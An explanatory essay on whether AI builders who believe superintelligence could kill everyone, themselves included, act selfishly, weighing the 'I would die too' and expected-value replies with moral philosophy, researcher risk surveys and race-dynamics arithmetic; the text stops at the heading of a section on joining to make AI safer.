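# Is it selfish to build advanced AI if its builders would die too? Shared extinction risk and the expected-value argument

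## The charge of selfishness and the two replies to it

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Some of the people doing this work believe that a superintelligence might kill everyone, including themselves and their families. Critics say it is selfish to keep building it while believing this. One common reply is that the builders would die too. The other is that everyone alive will die anyway unless something like advanced AI (superintelligence or a system close to it) prevents it, so even a large gamble may be worth taking.

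The dispute intensified in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". This is a charge of recklessness, and a critic has to add a motive to make it a charge of selfishness.

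*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. She reasons that if she stays away, another company will build it anyway, so her choice barely changes the risk. If she joins, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and the respect of important people, and perhaps some extra power if things turn out well. She would be benefiting from work that endangers everyone, which fits the ordinary notion of selfishness, roughly the pursuit of one's own interest while giving other people's interests less weight than one owes them. According to the website, this story is somewhat overdone, and optimism and long habituation to big risks explain more. But it also quotes Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, saying in June 2025 that even if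 AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

### "I would die too"

The same web page states the obvious difficulty for this charge in six words: "If everyone dies, they die too." As a defence of the builders, the thought runs like this:

1. A person acts selfishly only by gaining at other people's expense.
2. If superintelligence kills everyone, it kills its builders as well.
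3. So the builders stand to suffer the same loss as everyone else.
4. Someone who stands to suffer the same loss as everyone else is not gaining at their expense.
5. So the builders are not acting selfishly.

Nobody disputes the second premise. The argument depends mainly on the first and fourth, and an example in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) casts doubt on the fourth. A taxi driver reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes and carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by nearly five months on average, so the offer is terrible. That the driver would die too doesn't make it any better. Perhaps he enjoys jumping bridges or has another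 fare waiting. Then he gets most of the benefit from a risk that everyone in the car shares, including him.

The argument also has no premise about how likely the catastrophe is, so it works equally well or badly whether the chance of killing everyone is 1% or 90%. It therefore can't show that the risk is worth taking, even if it proves something about a builder's character.

### "We shall all die without it"

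The other reply does try to show that, and it needs a piece of arithmetic. The expected value of a choice is what you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

*expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …*

Suppose a patient has one year to live. A surgeon offers her an operation that kills 30% of patients and gives the survivors ten more years. Counting only years of life, the operation has an expected value of (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7 years, and refusing it has an expected value of 1 year. Seven is an average across patients, each of whom either dies in surgery or lives ten more years. It makes the operation look like a good bet, even though the same risk would be unacceptable in a dental check-up.

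Whether the surgery is a good bet depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen to her without it. If she could expect eight more years untreated, the same surgery would be a bad bet, because it would give her only seven on average. The second reply is the same comparison applied to AI. The baseline is what would happen if nobody built the system in question, and the counterpart of the surgery's 30% death rate is the catastrophe probability, *p*, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone.

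1. Everyone now alive will die, most of them within decades, unless something like superintelligence prevents it.
2. Launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p*, and would otherwise give living people much longer lives.
3. Unless *p* is very high, a launch therefore offers each living person more expected years of life than the baseline does.
4. A gamble that raises a person's expected years of life is good for that person.
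5. So builders who take the gamble are serving other people's interests along with their own, and are not acting selfishly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a mathematical model of this argument. Without numbers from such a model, the third step is unsupported, because "much longer" and "very high" could mean almost anything.

People often offer the two replies together, but either can hold where the other fails. The taxi driver can truthfully say that he would die too, but his gamble is still bad for everyone in the car. The surgeon can't say this, because she runs no risk and will collect her fee even if the patient dies. Yet the operation is a good bet for the patient, and nobody would call her selfish for offering it. The first reply is about who bears the loss if things go wrong, and the second is about whether there is a loss on average. A builder who has established only the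 first is in the taxi driver's position. To be in the surgeon's position, he would need to establish the second and also have the consent of the people he puts at risk, which he lacks and the surgeon has from her patient.

Builders also make a third argument, easily confused with the other two, that somebody else will build it if they don't. Musk said in the same interview that "it's happening whether I do it or not". This is a claim about the baseline. If it is true, a single engineer's baseline already includes nearly all of *p*, and her joining the work adds little to anyone's danger, including her own. Humanity's baseline is different, because humanity as a whole could in principle refrain. In remarks reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that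 companies overestimate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that even a single company could stop unilaterally.

### One death and everyone's death

The comparison with surgery breaks down because the risk from superintelligence is shared. If a hundred patients have the operation, about thirty die and seventy live, but if superintelligence is launched, either all eight billion people die of it or none do. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is the probability of death multiplied by the number of people. Häggström calculates that a launch with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people kills 8,000 on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses. That reservation doesn't apply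 at *p* = 10%, where the probability isn't tiny and the expected toll is 800 million.

A defender of the second reply can answer that the eight billion people now alive will all die of age or illness anyway, so if we count only their deaths, a catastrophe brings those deaths forward without changing the total. That count leaves out the later generations who would still be alive after eight billion ordinary deaths. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which the last people die, with whatever suffering and lost years it involves, from "Being Extinct", the condition afterwards, in which nobody exists. Torres holds that only the process is bad. Others, following Derek Parfit, hold that the condition is a further and immense loss, so that the step from 99% of humanity dying to 100% is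 far worse than the step from peace to 99%. The second reply can ignore that further loss on a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist, but not on an impersonal view, which also counts the good lives of people who might exist later.

"We shall all die without it" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that each of us will die, which is certain enough, or that humanity will die out, which is a contestable forecast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has defended a gamble on the second reading. In 2023, as Häggström reports, he proposed that each person name the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, which he called the Faust parameter. His own was 2%, because so much else threatens to wipe humanity out and AI might save it from those dangers. His argument depends on humanity's risk of extinction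 without AI, and we can't infer that risk from the fact that a patient has one year left to live.

Häggström warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model too, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive. (The chance of survival falls below half at the thirty-fifth release, where 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49.) Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe therefore has to specify which launch, or which series of launches, it covers.

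### Who believes in the risk, and how much

This debate would be beside the point if the builders thought the technology was safe. A company head who puts *p* at zero may be wrong, but he doesn't believe he is gambling. Several builders have said publicly that the technology may be dangerous, some of them long ago, and their companies kept building it. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Torres also quotes him from an interview that year saying that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something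 going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, though that category is wider than extinction.

Employees have recently been blunter. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which studies whether AI systems do what people intend. He backed Coxon within days and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the figure is his own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has also published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the three companies. In them, Irving says extinction is about as likely as not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at at least 10%, which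 he finds absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the danger. This is a respectable defence, but it differs from both replies because it denies that he is adding to the risk at all. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show that such beliefs exist inside the companies but not how common they are.

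These numbers also measure different things. Irving gave no time limit. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Some specialists doubt that such figures mean much. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction are too vague to test.

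AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a broader sample of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details of the survey, which was the group's fourth. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents entered the analysis. On the general question about the worst outcomes, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question (1,489 answers), 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers varied widely, and Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

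*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the survey question from the 2023 round, which asked respondents how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead either to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. So the 10% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, and the figure for extinction alone should be lower. But the question also isn't conditional on anyone launching a superintelligence, and the risk if somebody does should be higher. A researcher who answers 10% and thinks there is an even chance that nobody ever will is implying something like 20% if somebody does. The survey median is therefore not an estimate of *p*, and anyone who uses it as one in the second reply is making at least two unstated adjustments. The respondents also aren't quite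 the people whom the critics accuse, because the leading companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts looked for names.

AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, the current pace by 29% and a slower one by 34%. So 63% favoured the current pace or a faster one, while 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 14% of researchers must have held both views.

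## What makes an act selfish

A researcher who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and still favours a faster pace may be selfish, mistaken or right. It is hard to tell which, partly because people in this dispute use "self-interest", "selfishness" and "egoism" almost interchangeably, although the three words mean different things.

### Self-interest, selfishness and egoism

Self-interest is what is good for the agent, whether or not it harms anyone else. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) sets out the main theories. Some theories say it is getting what you want, or at least what you want for yourself. Others say it is having things such as knowledge or virtue, which are valuable whether or not you want them, and some combine the two views. The choice of theory hardly matters for AI builders, because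 dying early along with your family is bad for you on any plausible version. Which desires count as self-regarding matters more. A wish for your own pleasure counts, but a wish that other people do well doesn't, even though you'll be pleased if it comes true.

To call an act selfish is to criticize it, and many self-interested acts don't deserve that criticism. Lander University's notes on the philosopher James Rachels give the examples of coming to class and buying a car, which are in your interest but not selfish. Buying the car with your sister's savings would be selfish, because you'd be giving her interests less weight than you owe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* makes the same distinction, noting that ultimately caring only about your own welfare "needn't always amount to selfishness".

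Egoism is a family of theories. Psychological egoism is the claim that everyone's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. Ethical egoism is the claim that people morally ought to do whatever best serves their own interest, and rational egoism is the same claim about what they ought to do all things considered. If psychological egoism were true, it would be pointless to single out AI builders as self-interested, because everyone else, including their critics and people who care for others, such as nurses, would also be pursuing their own welfare.

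Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) traces much of the theory's appeal to a logical mistake. One popular argument is that I always act on my own motives, so I must always be after something for myself. The premise is true of anyone who acts at all, but it doesn't show what my motives aim at. Feinberg retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of a muddy slough, then tells his companion that this was the essence of selfishness because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. But leaving the piglets could only have disturbed his peace of mind if he cared what happened to them. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who says it would make her happy to cure Alzheimer's hasn't admitted to being selfish.

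The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and the other pushes somebody else onto it. Both do what they most want to do, but a theory on which they are equally selfish makes the word useless. In experiments, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who feel more empathy for someone help them more. Giving these people an easy way to escape their own distress didn't make them help less, as it should have if they were only trying to relieve it. They also didn't help less when they believed that nobody would find out. These results don't rule out every egoistic explanation, but they make the theory hard to believe.

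A weaker claim, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, is still defensible. He thought people do act unselfishly, but only rarely, and typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. If he was right, a critic who suspects self-interest behind a very well-paid and dangerous job is probably correct, but still needs evidence about the particular person.

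An ethical egoist would accept the critic's description and deny that it describes a fault. The usual defense of this position is that egoists need other people's cooperation and have reason to fear their retaliation, so they do best by treating others decently. The encyclopedia objects that this gives an egoist no reason to be decent to people who can neither help nor hurt him. A company in San Francisco needs nothing from most of the eight billion people it may be endangering, and nobody will be left to retaliate if everyone dies, so the only protection egoism offers them is the builder's own wish to stay alive.

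### Motive, outcome and weight

When we call an act selfish, we may be judging what the agent wanted, who stood to gain and lose, or how much weight the agent gave other people's interests. These usually go together, so we seldom separate them. For example, a soldier who pushes another man onto a grenade wants to save himself, survives while the other man dies, and treats that man's life as worth less than his own.

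In "Egoism and Moral Scepticism", as Oxford University Press summarises it, Rachels argues that whether an action is selfish depends on its object, meaning what the person is trying to achieve. If I want other people to flourish and act on that desire, I am acting unselfishly, even if I get satisfaction from it. This test works well for recognising unselfish acts, but it counts too many acts as selfish, since I can want a car for myself without wronging anybody.

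The motive test also implies that some terrible people aren't selfish. Feinberg, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, observes that malice is generally no more selfish than kindness, because people have often ruined themselves to injure an enemy. A pilot who deliberately crashes his airliner out of hatred for humanity isn't selfish, but he is much worse than most selfish people. So even if a builder of advanced AI could show that his motives were entirely unselfish, that wouldn't show that he ought to build it.

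Judging an act by its outcomes means asking who could expect to gain or lose from it, given what the agent knew at the time, rather than how things turned out. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still put other people in danger for his own convenience.

The weight test compares what the agent did with what he would have done if he had given other people's interests the weight he should. The right weight depends on the case. Under common-sense morality, you may keep a job that somebody else would get slightly more out of, but you may not leave a man to drown to keep your sleeve dry. We can usually recognise clear cases, such as risking other people's lives for a modest benefit to yourself, without knowing the exact weight.

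### People who share the risk

"I would die too" is a narrow claim about outcomes, since it covers the builder's possible loss but not the possible gain. Ordinary cases show how little it does to settle whether building advanced AI is selfish.

A man who has had too much to drink offers three friends a lift home. They could all take a taxi, but then he would have to come back for his car in the morning. Suppose that driving carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and that each of them has forty years left to live. The risk then shortens each of their lives by about three and a half hours on average. If having the car at home tonight is worth four hours of life to him, driving leaves him half an hour better off on average. His friends get nothing that a taxi wouldn't give them, and together they lose ten and a half hours. So he should drive only if an hour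 of a friend's life is worth less than three minutes of his own. Real drunk drivers don't make this calculation, and those who give their passengers too little weight usually do so by not thinking about them.

An act can be selfish even when other people share the gain as well as the danger. A charter pilot wants to get home for his daughter's birthday, but there is a storm on the way. His passengers want to get home too, so they would also benefit if he flew. Whether he is being selfish depends on what he would do if the wishes were reversed. If he would fly into the same storm to get a passenger to her daughter's birthday, he may be reckless or a bad judge of weather, but he is treating her wishes like his own. If he would tell her to wait until morning, he is giving himself a privilege he would deny her, and the fact that she also gets home early doesn't excuse him.

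Suppose a ship's captain steers through a reef to reach a wreck whose treasure everyone aboard will share equally. He and each of the sailors have the same amount to gain, the same amount to lose and the same appetite for risk, so the route is a good bet for him exactly when it is a good bet for each of them. Even if he thinks only of his own share, he will choose the same route as a captain who loved his crew. The act is therefore not selfish, though he may well be a selfish man. A sailor could still object that nobody asked him, but he would be objecting to the captain's authority rather than his greed.

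The captain's innocence depends heavily on that supposition. If he will go to prison unless he can pay his creditors in port, his interests no longer match the crew's. He will accept a risk that is good for him and bad for them, even though the shares are still equal and he would drown with them.

A father puts his family's savings of $40,000 on red at roulette because doubling the money would pay for his daughter's degree. He wants nothing for himself, and if he loses, he will be as poor as the rest of the family. But with 18 red pockets out of 37, the bet returns about $38,900 on average. He has been foolish with money that wasn't only his, but he hasn't been selfish. If he had bet for the thrill, he would have been selfish as well as foolish, though his family would have faced the same odds.

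Sharing a risk is neither sufficient for unselfishness, as the drunk driver shows, nor necessary, since the surgeon with the dying patient ran none of the risk herself. It is at most evidence. A captain who sails in his own ship gives the crew some reason to think he believes it is sound, since he presumably doesn't want to drown. But if a builder sails after saying publicly that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking, the crew can't infer that he thinks it is sound, and we still need to know why he is sailing.

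These cases also show that the argument behind "I would die too" is ambiguous. Its premise is that people act selfishly only when they gain at others' expense. If "gain" means end up better off, the premise is false, because a drunk driver who kills himself and his friends ends up no better off but was still selfish. If it means stand to gain, the premise is more plausible, but someone who shares the loss can still be selfish. The driver stands to gain from every journey that goes well, while his friends get nothing extra for the danger. An AI engineer may gain even if the system eventually kills her, because her salary and status can arrive years before anyone learns whether it is safe.

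An act can be self-interested without being selfish, which favours the builders. Imagine a woman who lives below a cracked dam, along with four hundred neighbours. She spends her weekends repairing it and thinks only of her own house. Everyone in the valley gains as much as she does, so it would be odd to call her selfish. According to Lander University's ethics notes, acting in your own interest isn't necessarily incompatible with the interest of others. The same goes for a builder who doesn't want to die of cancer and works on a technology that would cure everybody's. If the gamble really is as good for other people as it is for him, he does them no wrong by wanting it for himself.

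But suppose the woman's repair has a one-in-ten chance of bursting the dam. She can't justify it by saying that she accepts the risk and that her own house would flood too. She has to at least find out whether her neighbours accept the risk.

### What builders say they want

Few builders have explained their reasons at length, but Jeff Clune does in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Clune is a computer scientist and a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company focused on self-improving AI. He writes that he has lost many nights' sleep over the dangers, and he co-authored a paper in *Science* that urged humanity to prioritise AI safety.

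He is going ahead mainly because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could relieve or end the loss of children to leukaemia, the lack of clean water, and the destruction of ecosystems. He also believes humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He thinks his kind of research can help with that. He and colleagues have developed methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can fix weaknesses.

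If we take Clune at his word, he passes Rachels's test, because everything he says he wants is for other people or for the planet. Founders usually own a good part of their companies, so he probably stands to make a lot of money if his succeeds, but he discloses the company in his opening paragraph.

His argument about outcomes is weaker. He gives no probability of catastrophe, and he concludes that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks". That isn't enough, because a gamble that will probably go well can still be a bad one. Jumping the canal in a taxi was 99% likely to go well, but it was a terrible offer because the other 1% was so bad.

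Clune does give some weight to how other people will fare. For instance, he says society will have to rethink how it allocates resources so that the least well-off benefit. He doesn't say what level of risk would make him stop, perhaps because he believes somebody will build the technology anyway. Readers who doubt that it's inevitable will want to know what that level is.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the builders, claim in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that some people who defend the gamble as a way of saving the dying will "more quietly" admit that they want immortality for themselves. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, these people would risk the life of everyone on the planet for even a small chance that they and their loved ones could have it, which the two call "mustache-twirling villainy".

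They don't name these people or say how many they have met, and they are campaigning against the work these people do. This is therefore one side's report of private conversations, and nobody else can check it. But the motive is possible, which raises the question of what would be villainous about it.

A builder who wants to live for ever is selfish if he would gamble on advanced AI whatever it did to everybody else, because he then gives other people's lives almost no weight. The wish to live for a very long time harms nobody. Another builder might want immortality just as badly, but take the gamble only if it were a good bet for other people too, and give it up if he learned that it wasn't. Elon Musk has said that he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. His remark expresses a wish about himself, though one closer to curiosity than to greed, and we can't tell from it how much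 weight he gives to people who would rather not see it happen.

Many motives will be mixed. A researcher might want superintelligence soon enough to save her 78-year-old mother. By Rachels's test this is unselfish, because she wants it for somebody else, and Kavka would have expected it, because he thought people were most often unselfish toward their families. She may still be giving strangers too little weight. We don't blame people for loving their own mothers more than other people's, and she is free to spend her time and money accordingly. This preference is harder to defend when she is deciding what risks strangers will run, much as it would be wrong for a judge to let love for his son affect a sentence.

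### Judging the motive and judging the argument

People are often wrong about their own motives. Hugh LaFollette, in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, points out that someone may think she acted from principle or concern for another person, then realise later that she mainly wanted a favour in return or a better image in the community. Feinberg agrees that self-deception is common but denies that this justifies assuming the worst of everyone. He adds that only the agent can be certain what conscious motives prompted an act. A builder of advanced AI can therefore be sincere about his motives and still be wrong about them.

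Batson separated motives that normally occur together by changing the situation so that they would lead to different behaviour. His method suggests similar questions about AI. Would the builder still take the gamble if the cures would arrive a year after his death? Would the engineer do the same work for a civil servant's salary? Would either of them accept the same *p* from a rival company that would get the money and the credit? Someone who believes the risk is 10% in both his own laboratory and a competitor's, but finds it tolerable in his own and outrageous in the other, is like the pilot who would have told his passenger to wait until morning.

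Whether a gamble is selfish doesn't determine whether it is a good one. Even if the surgeon cares only about her fee, the operation is just as good a bet for the patient, who gives up six years of expected life if she refuses it because the surgeon is greedy. A good motive doesn't improve a bad bet either. The father at the roulette table would have lost money if he had kept playing, despite his good motive.

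A selfish motive is still a reason to check the figures, but the strength of that reason depends on the case. The surgeon's 30% death rate comes from hospital records that another doctor can inspect. Her figure could also be badly wrong without changing the answer, because for a patient with one year to live, the operation increases expected lifespan unless the death rate reaches 90%. If the patient could expect eight more years untreated, the operation would reduce expected lifespan at any death rate above 20%. A surgeon who understated the 30% risk as 15% would then be persuading her patient to have an operation that shortens life on average.

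There are no past cases of superintelligence to draw on, so the value of *p*, the length of the lives it might offer and what would happen without AI are all matters of judgement. A builder's interests can therefore influence his estimates even if he never lies. The sensible response is to ask for the reasons behind each number and to look for estimates from people who would benefit from a different answer.

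In an older dispute, people trying to reduce the risk from AI were also accused of self-interest. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and complained that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* objects that such people look self-serving if they are computer scientists and uninformed if they aren't. One commenter on the response added that a critic could also call people who campaign against poverty or for animals self-serving, and urged Matthews to criticise the arguments instead of the people.

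Yudkowsky and Soares call the immortality-seekers villains, but they also answer them on their own terms. They argue that having your brain preserved gives you a better chance of a very long life than a rogue superintelligence would, so even someone who cared for nobody else should prefer it to the gamble. Anyone defending the gamble against this argument has to dispute those odds.

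## Why people who share a risk may still take too much of it

People also use "I would die too" to reassure others that AI builders, who want to live, won't build anything too dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also appeals to the wish to live, although he is himself worried about superintelligence. He finds it too glib to suspect, as some people do, that experts who dismiss the danger do so to get rich, because those experts "have far more interest in remaining alive".

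Someone building advanced AI is deciding whether to accept some chance of dying, perhaps years from now, in return for rewards that start this month. She may accept that risk even though she wants to live, just as some drivers who want to live still text at the wheel. Hardly anyone would knowingly die for a higher share price, probably, but builders don't face that choice.

### What the risk costs the builder

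In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace gives two reasons why more than a few people might deploy an AI system known to endanger humanity. The danger may matter little to them compared with what they gain, even if they care unusually strongly about humanity's future. And if they expect others to deploy such systems anyway, they achieve little by holding back.

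In one of Grace's examples, a person chooses between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. He believes that relying on AI systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and he minds this, but his own case makes so little difference that he won't pay $9,900 to avoid it. In another, a person decides whether to deploy the largest model so far, which she thinks has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity's existence. Calling it off would badly damage her career. If she values humanity's future ten times as much as her career, a 1% chance of losing that future is as bad to her as losing a tenth of her career, so she will deploy the model if calling it off would do more damage than that.

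Suppose a project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and its builder would otherwise live another forty years. Her expected loss is 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 years of life, or about 15 days. The world's 8.2 billion or so people all face the same added risk, so the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

A fairly small reward can outweigh the loss of fifteen days. If she values a year of her life at $300,000, the loss is worth $12,000, about a week's pay for someone on $600,000 a year. Plenty of people would give up two weeks of life to be famous for building the first superintelligence. One chance in a thousand of living an extra hundred years would also be enough, since it is worth 36 days on average. None of these rewards comes close to making up for 8.2 million deaths. If everyone has forty years left on average, and we value their lost time at her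 rate, the total loss is about $98 trillion.

In economics, a negative externality is harm that a decision causes to people other than the person making it. A factory owner who lives in the same town as his factory breathes its smoke too, but he breathes only one person's share and keeps all the profit. He will therefore pollute more than the town would choose to allow, even if he dislikes smoke as much as his neighbours do. Grace similarly concludes that a person who risks human extinction for private gain "will take more risk than is socially optimal".

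The sum leaves out what other people gain from the project. If the project gave everyone on Earth something worth more than 15 days of life, such as a modest improvement in medicine, it would be a good bet for them too, at least counting only people now alive. So the externality doesn't by itself show that the project is a bad bet.

Wanting to live sets some limit on the risk she will accept. If her reward is worth one year of life, she'll refuse any project that adds more than 2.5 percentage points of risk, because 2.5% of her remaining forty years is one year. But that limit is far too high once everyone's lost years are counted. If ten thousand staff each received a reward worth a year of life and nobody else received anything, the rewards would make up for the world's lost years only if the added risk were below about one in 33 million. Delay raises her limit further. If the catastrophe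 would come twenty years from now, it would take only twenty of her forty years, so she would accept twice the risk for the same reward. Grace expects that in many scenarios the harm would arrive decades after the decisions that caused it.

All this assumes that the builder cares only about herself, and even a little concern for strangers can change the result. Suppose she gives each stranger a millionth of the weight she gives herself. Then 8.2 billion strangers together count for 8,200 times as much as she does, and adding 0.1 percentage point of risk is as bad to her as losing 328 years of life, which no salary would make up for. She would accept the project for a reward worth one year only if she gave each stranger less than about one 300-millionth of the weight she gives herself.

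Few people think that strangers matter so little. More likely, a builder who takes the risk hasn't done the sum, or her concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people at risk, which psychologists call scope neglect. Grace notes that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares see scope neglect in Dario Amodei's remark that his risk estimate of 10 to 25% left a 75 to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Grace's argument is therefore about people with ordinary, limited concern for others. A builder who counted every life equally would refuse risks much smaller than those she would refuse for her own safety alone.

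People also protect themselves only against dangers they believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares recall Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car, train and plane before an experimental engine exploded and killed him in 1930. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Both men misjudged the danger even though their own safety depended on judging it correctly. Nielsen argues that AI will make such mistakes easier, because its early benefits will be real and people who worry about extinction will mostly keep seeming wrong. Meanwhile, people who bet on the technology gain money and status, and people tend to adopt the beliefs of their side. So even if a builder wants to live, other desires can influence what she believes about the danger as well as what she does.

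### If somebody else will build it anyway

Grace's other reason is that a race shrinks the risk that any one person feels responsible for. If a company with 5,000 employees adds 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, an average employee's share is 0.001 of a point, which shortens her expected life by about three and a half hours. She may add even less than that, since the company would replace her if she left. But the same share also amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, and if replacement cancelled 99% of her effect, 820 would remain. Even a tiny contribution to a risk this large is serious, so she can dismiss hers only if her effect is almost exactly zero.

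Whether a single company adds any risk depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose ten companies are racing, and whichever wins will build a system with an 18% chance of killing everyone. If one company drops out, another will win and the risk will still be 18%. Every company can truthfully claim that it adds nothing, yet the risk would vanish if all ten dropped out. Similarly, a firing squad kills a prisoner even though he would still have died if any one member had not fired.

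Now suppose instead that all ten companies will launch their own systems, and that each system has a separate 2% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is again about 18%, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. But a company that drops out now lowers it to 16.6%, which saves about 137 million lives on average. "Somebody else will build it" is no excuse in this case, because each system adds to the total risk instead of replacing another system.

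Even when it is true that a rival will go ahead, the companies may all be making themselves worse off. Häggström compares builders who reason this way, under the pull of market incentives, to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by being uncooperative whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose the heads of two companies each have forty years to live. For each of them, racing brings rewards worth three years of life. Each company that races adds 5 percentage points of risk, which costs every person on Earth two years on average. Leaving aside any benefit to the public, the results in years of life are:

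| | Added risk | A head who races | A head who holds back | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| One races | 5 points | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 10 points | −1 | – | −4 |

Each head is a year better off racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up a year worse off than if neither had, while everybody else loses four years.

In this example, two entirely selfish people would want a binding agreement to stop because they share the risk, but that depends on how dangerous they think racing is. If each company added less than 3.75 points of risk, both heads would be better off if both raced than if both stopped. They wouldn't want an agreement, even though other people might lose nearly three years each. If each company added more than 7.5 points, neither head would race. Sharing the risk therefore helps most when builders believe it is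 large. It doesn't help them reach a deal that protects other people from risks the builders are happy to take.

Builders can also be wrong about what their rivals are doing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

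Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning explains less of the AI race than cynics suppose, although they report that some people at AI companies do say that a race to the bottom is inevitable and that they may as well join in and have fun. They say that when parents now ask engineers why they are building this technology, the engineers answer that otherwise China will do it first, which isn't what people said when OpenAI began. They suspect that the engineers came up with this justification afterwards. In their view, the founders had convinced themselves that everything would be fine, while the people who took the danger most seriously never started AI companies. They also guess that some executives who talk about the end of the world don't believe in it the way people believe in traffic before crossing a road.

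These are guesses about other people's minds, as the two admit, and they come from opponents. But if the guesses are right, changing the incentives wouldn't be enough, because a company head who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to sign an agreement to avoid it.

### Joining in order to make it safer

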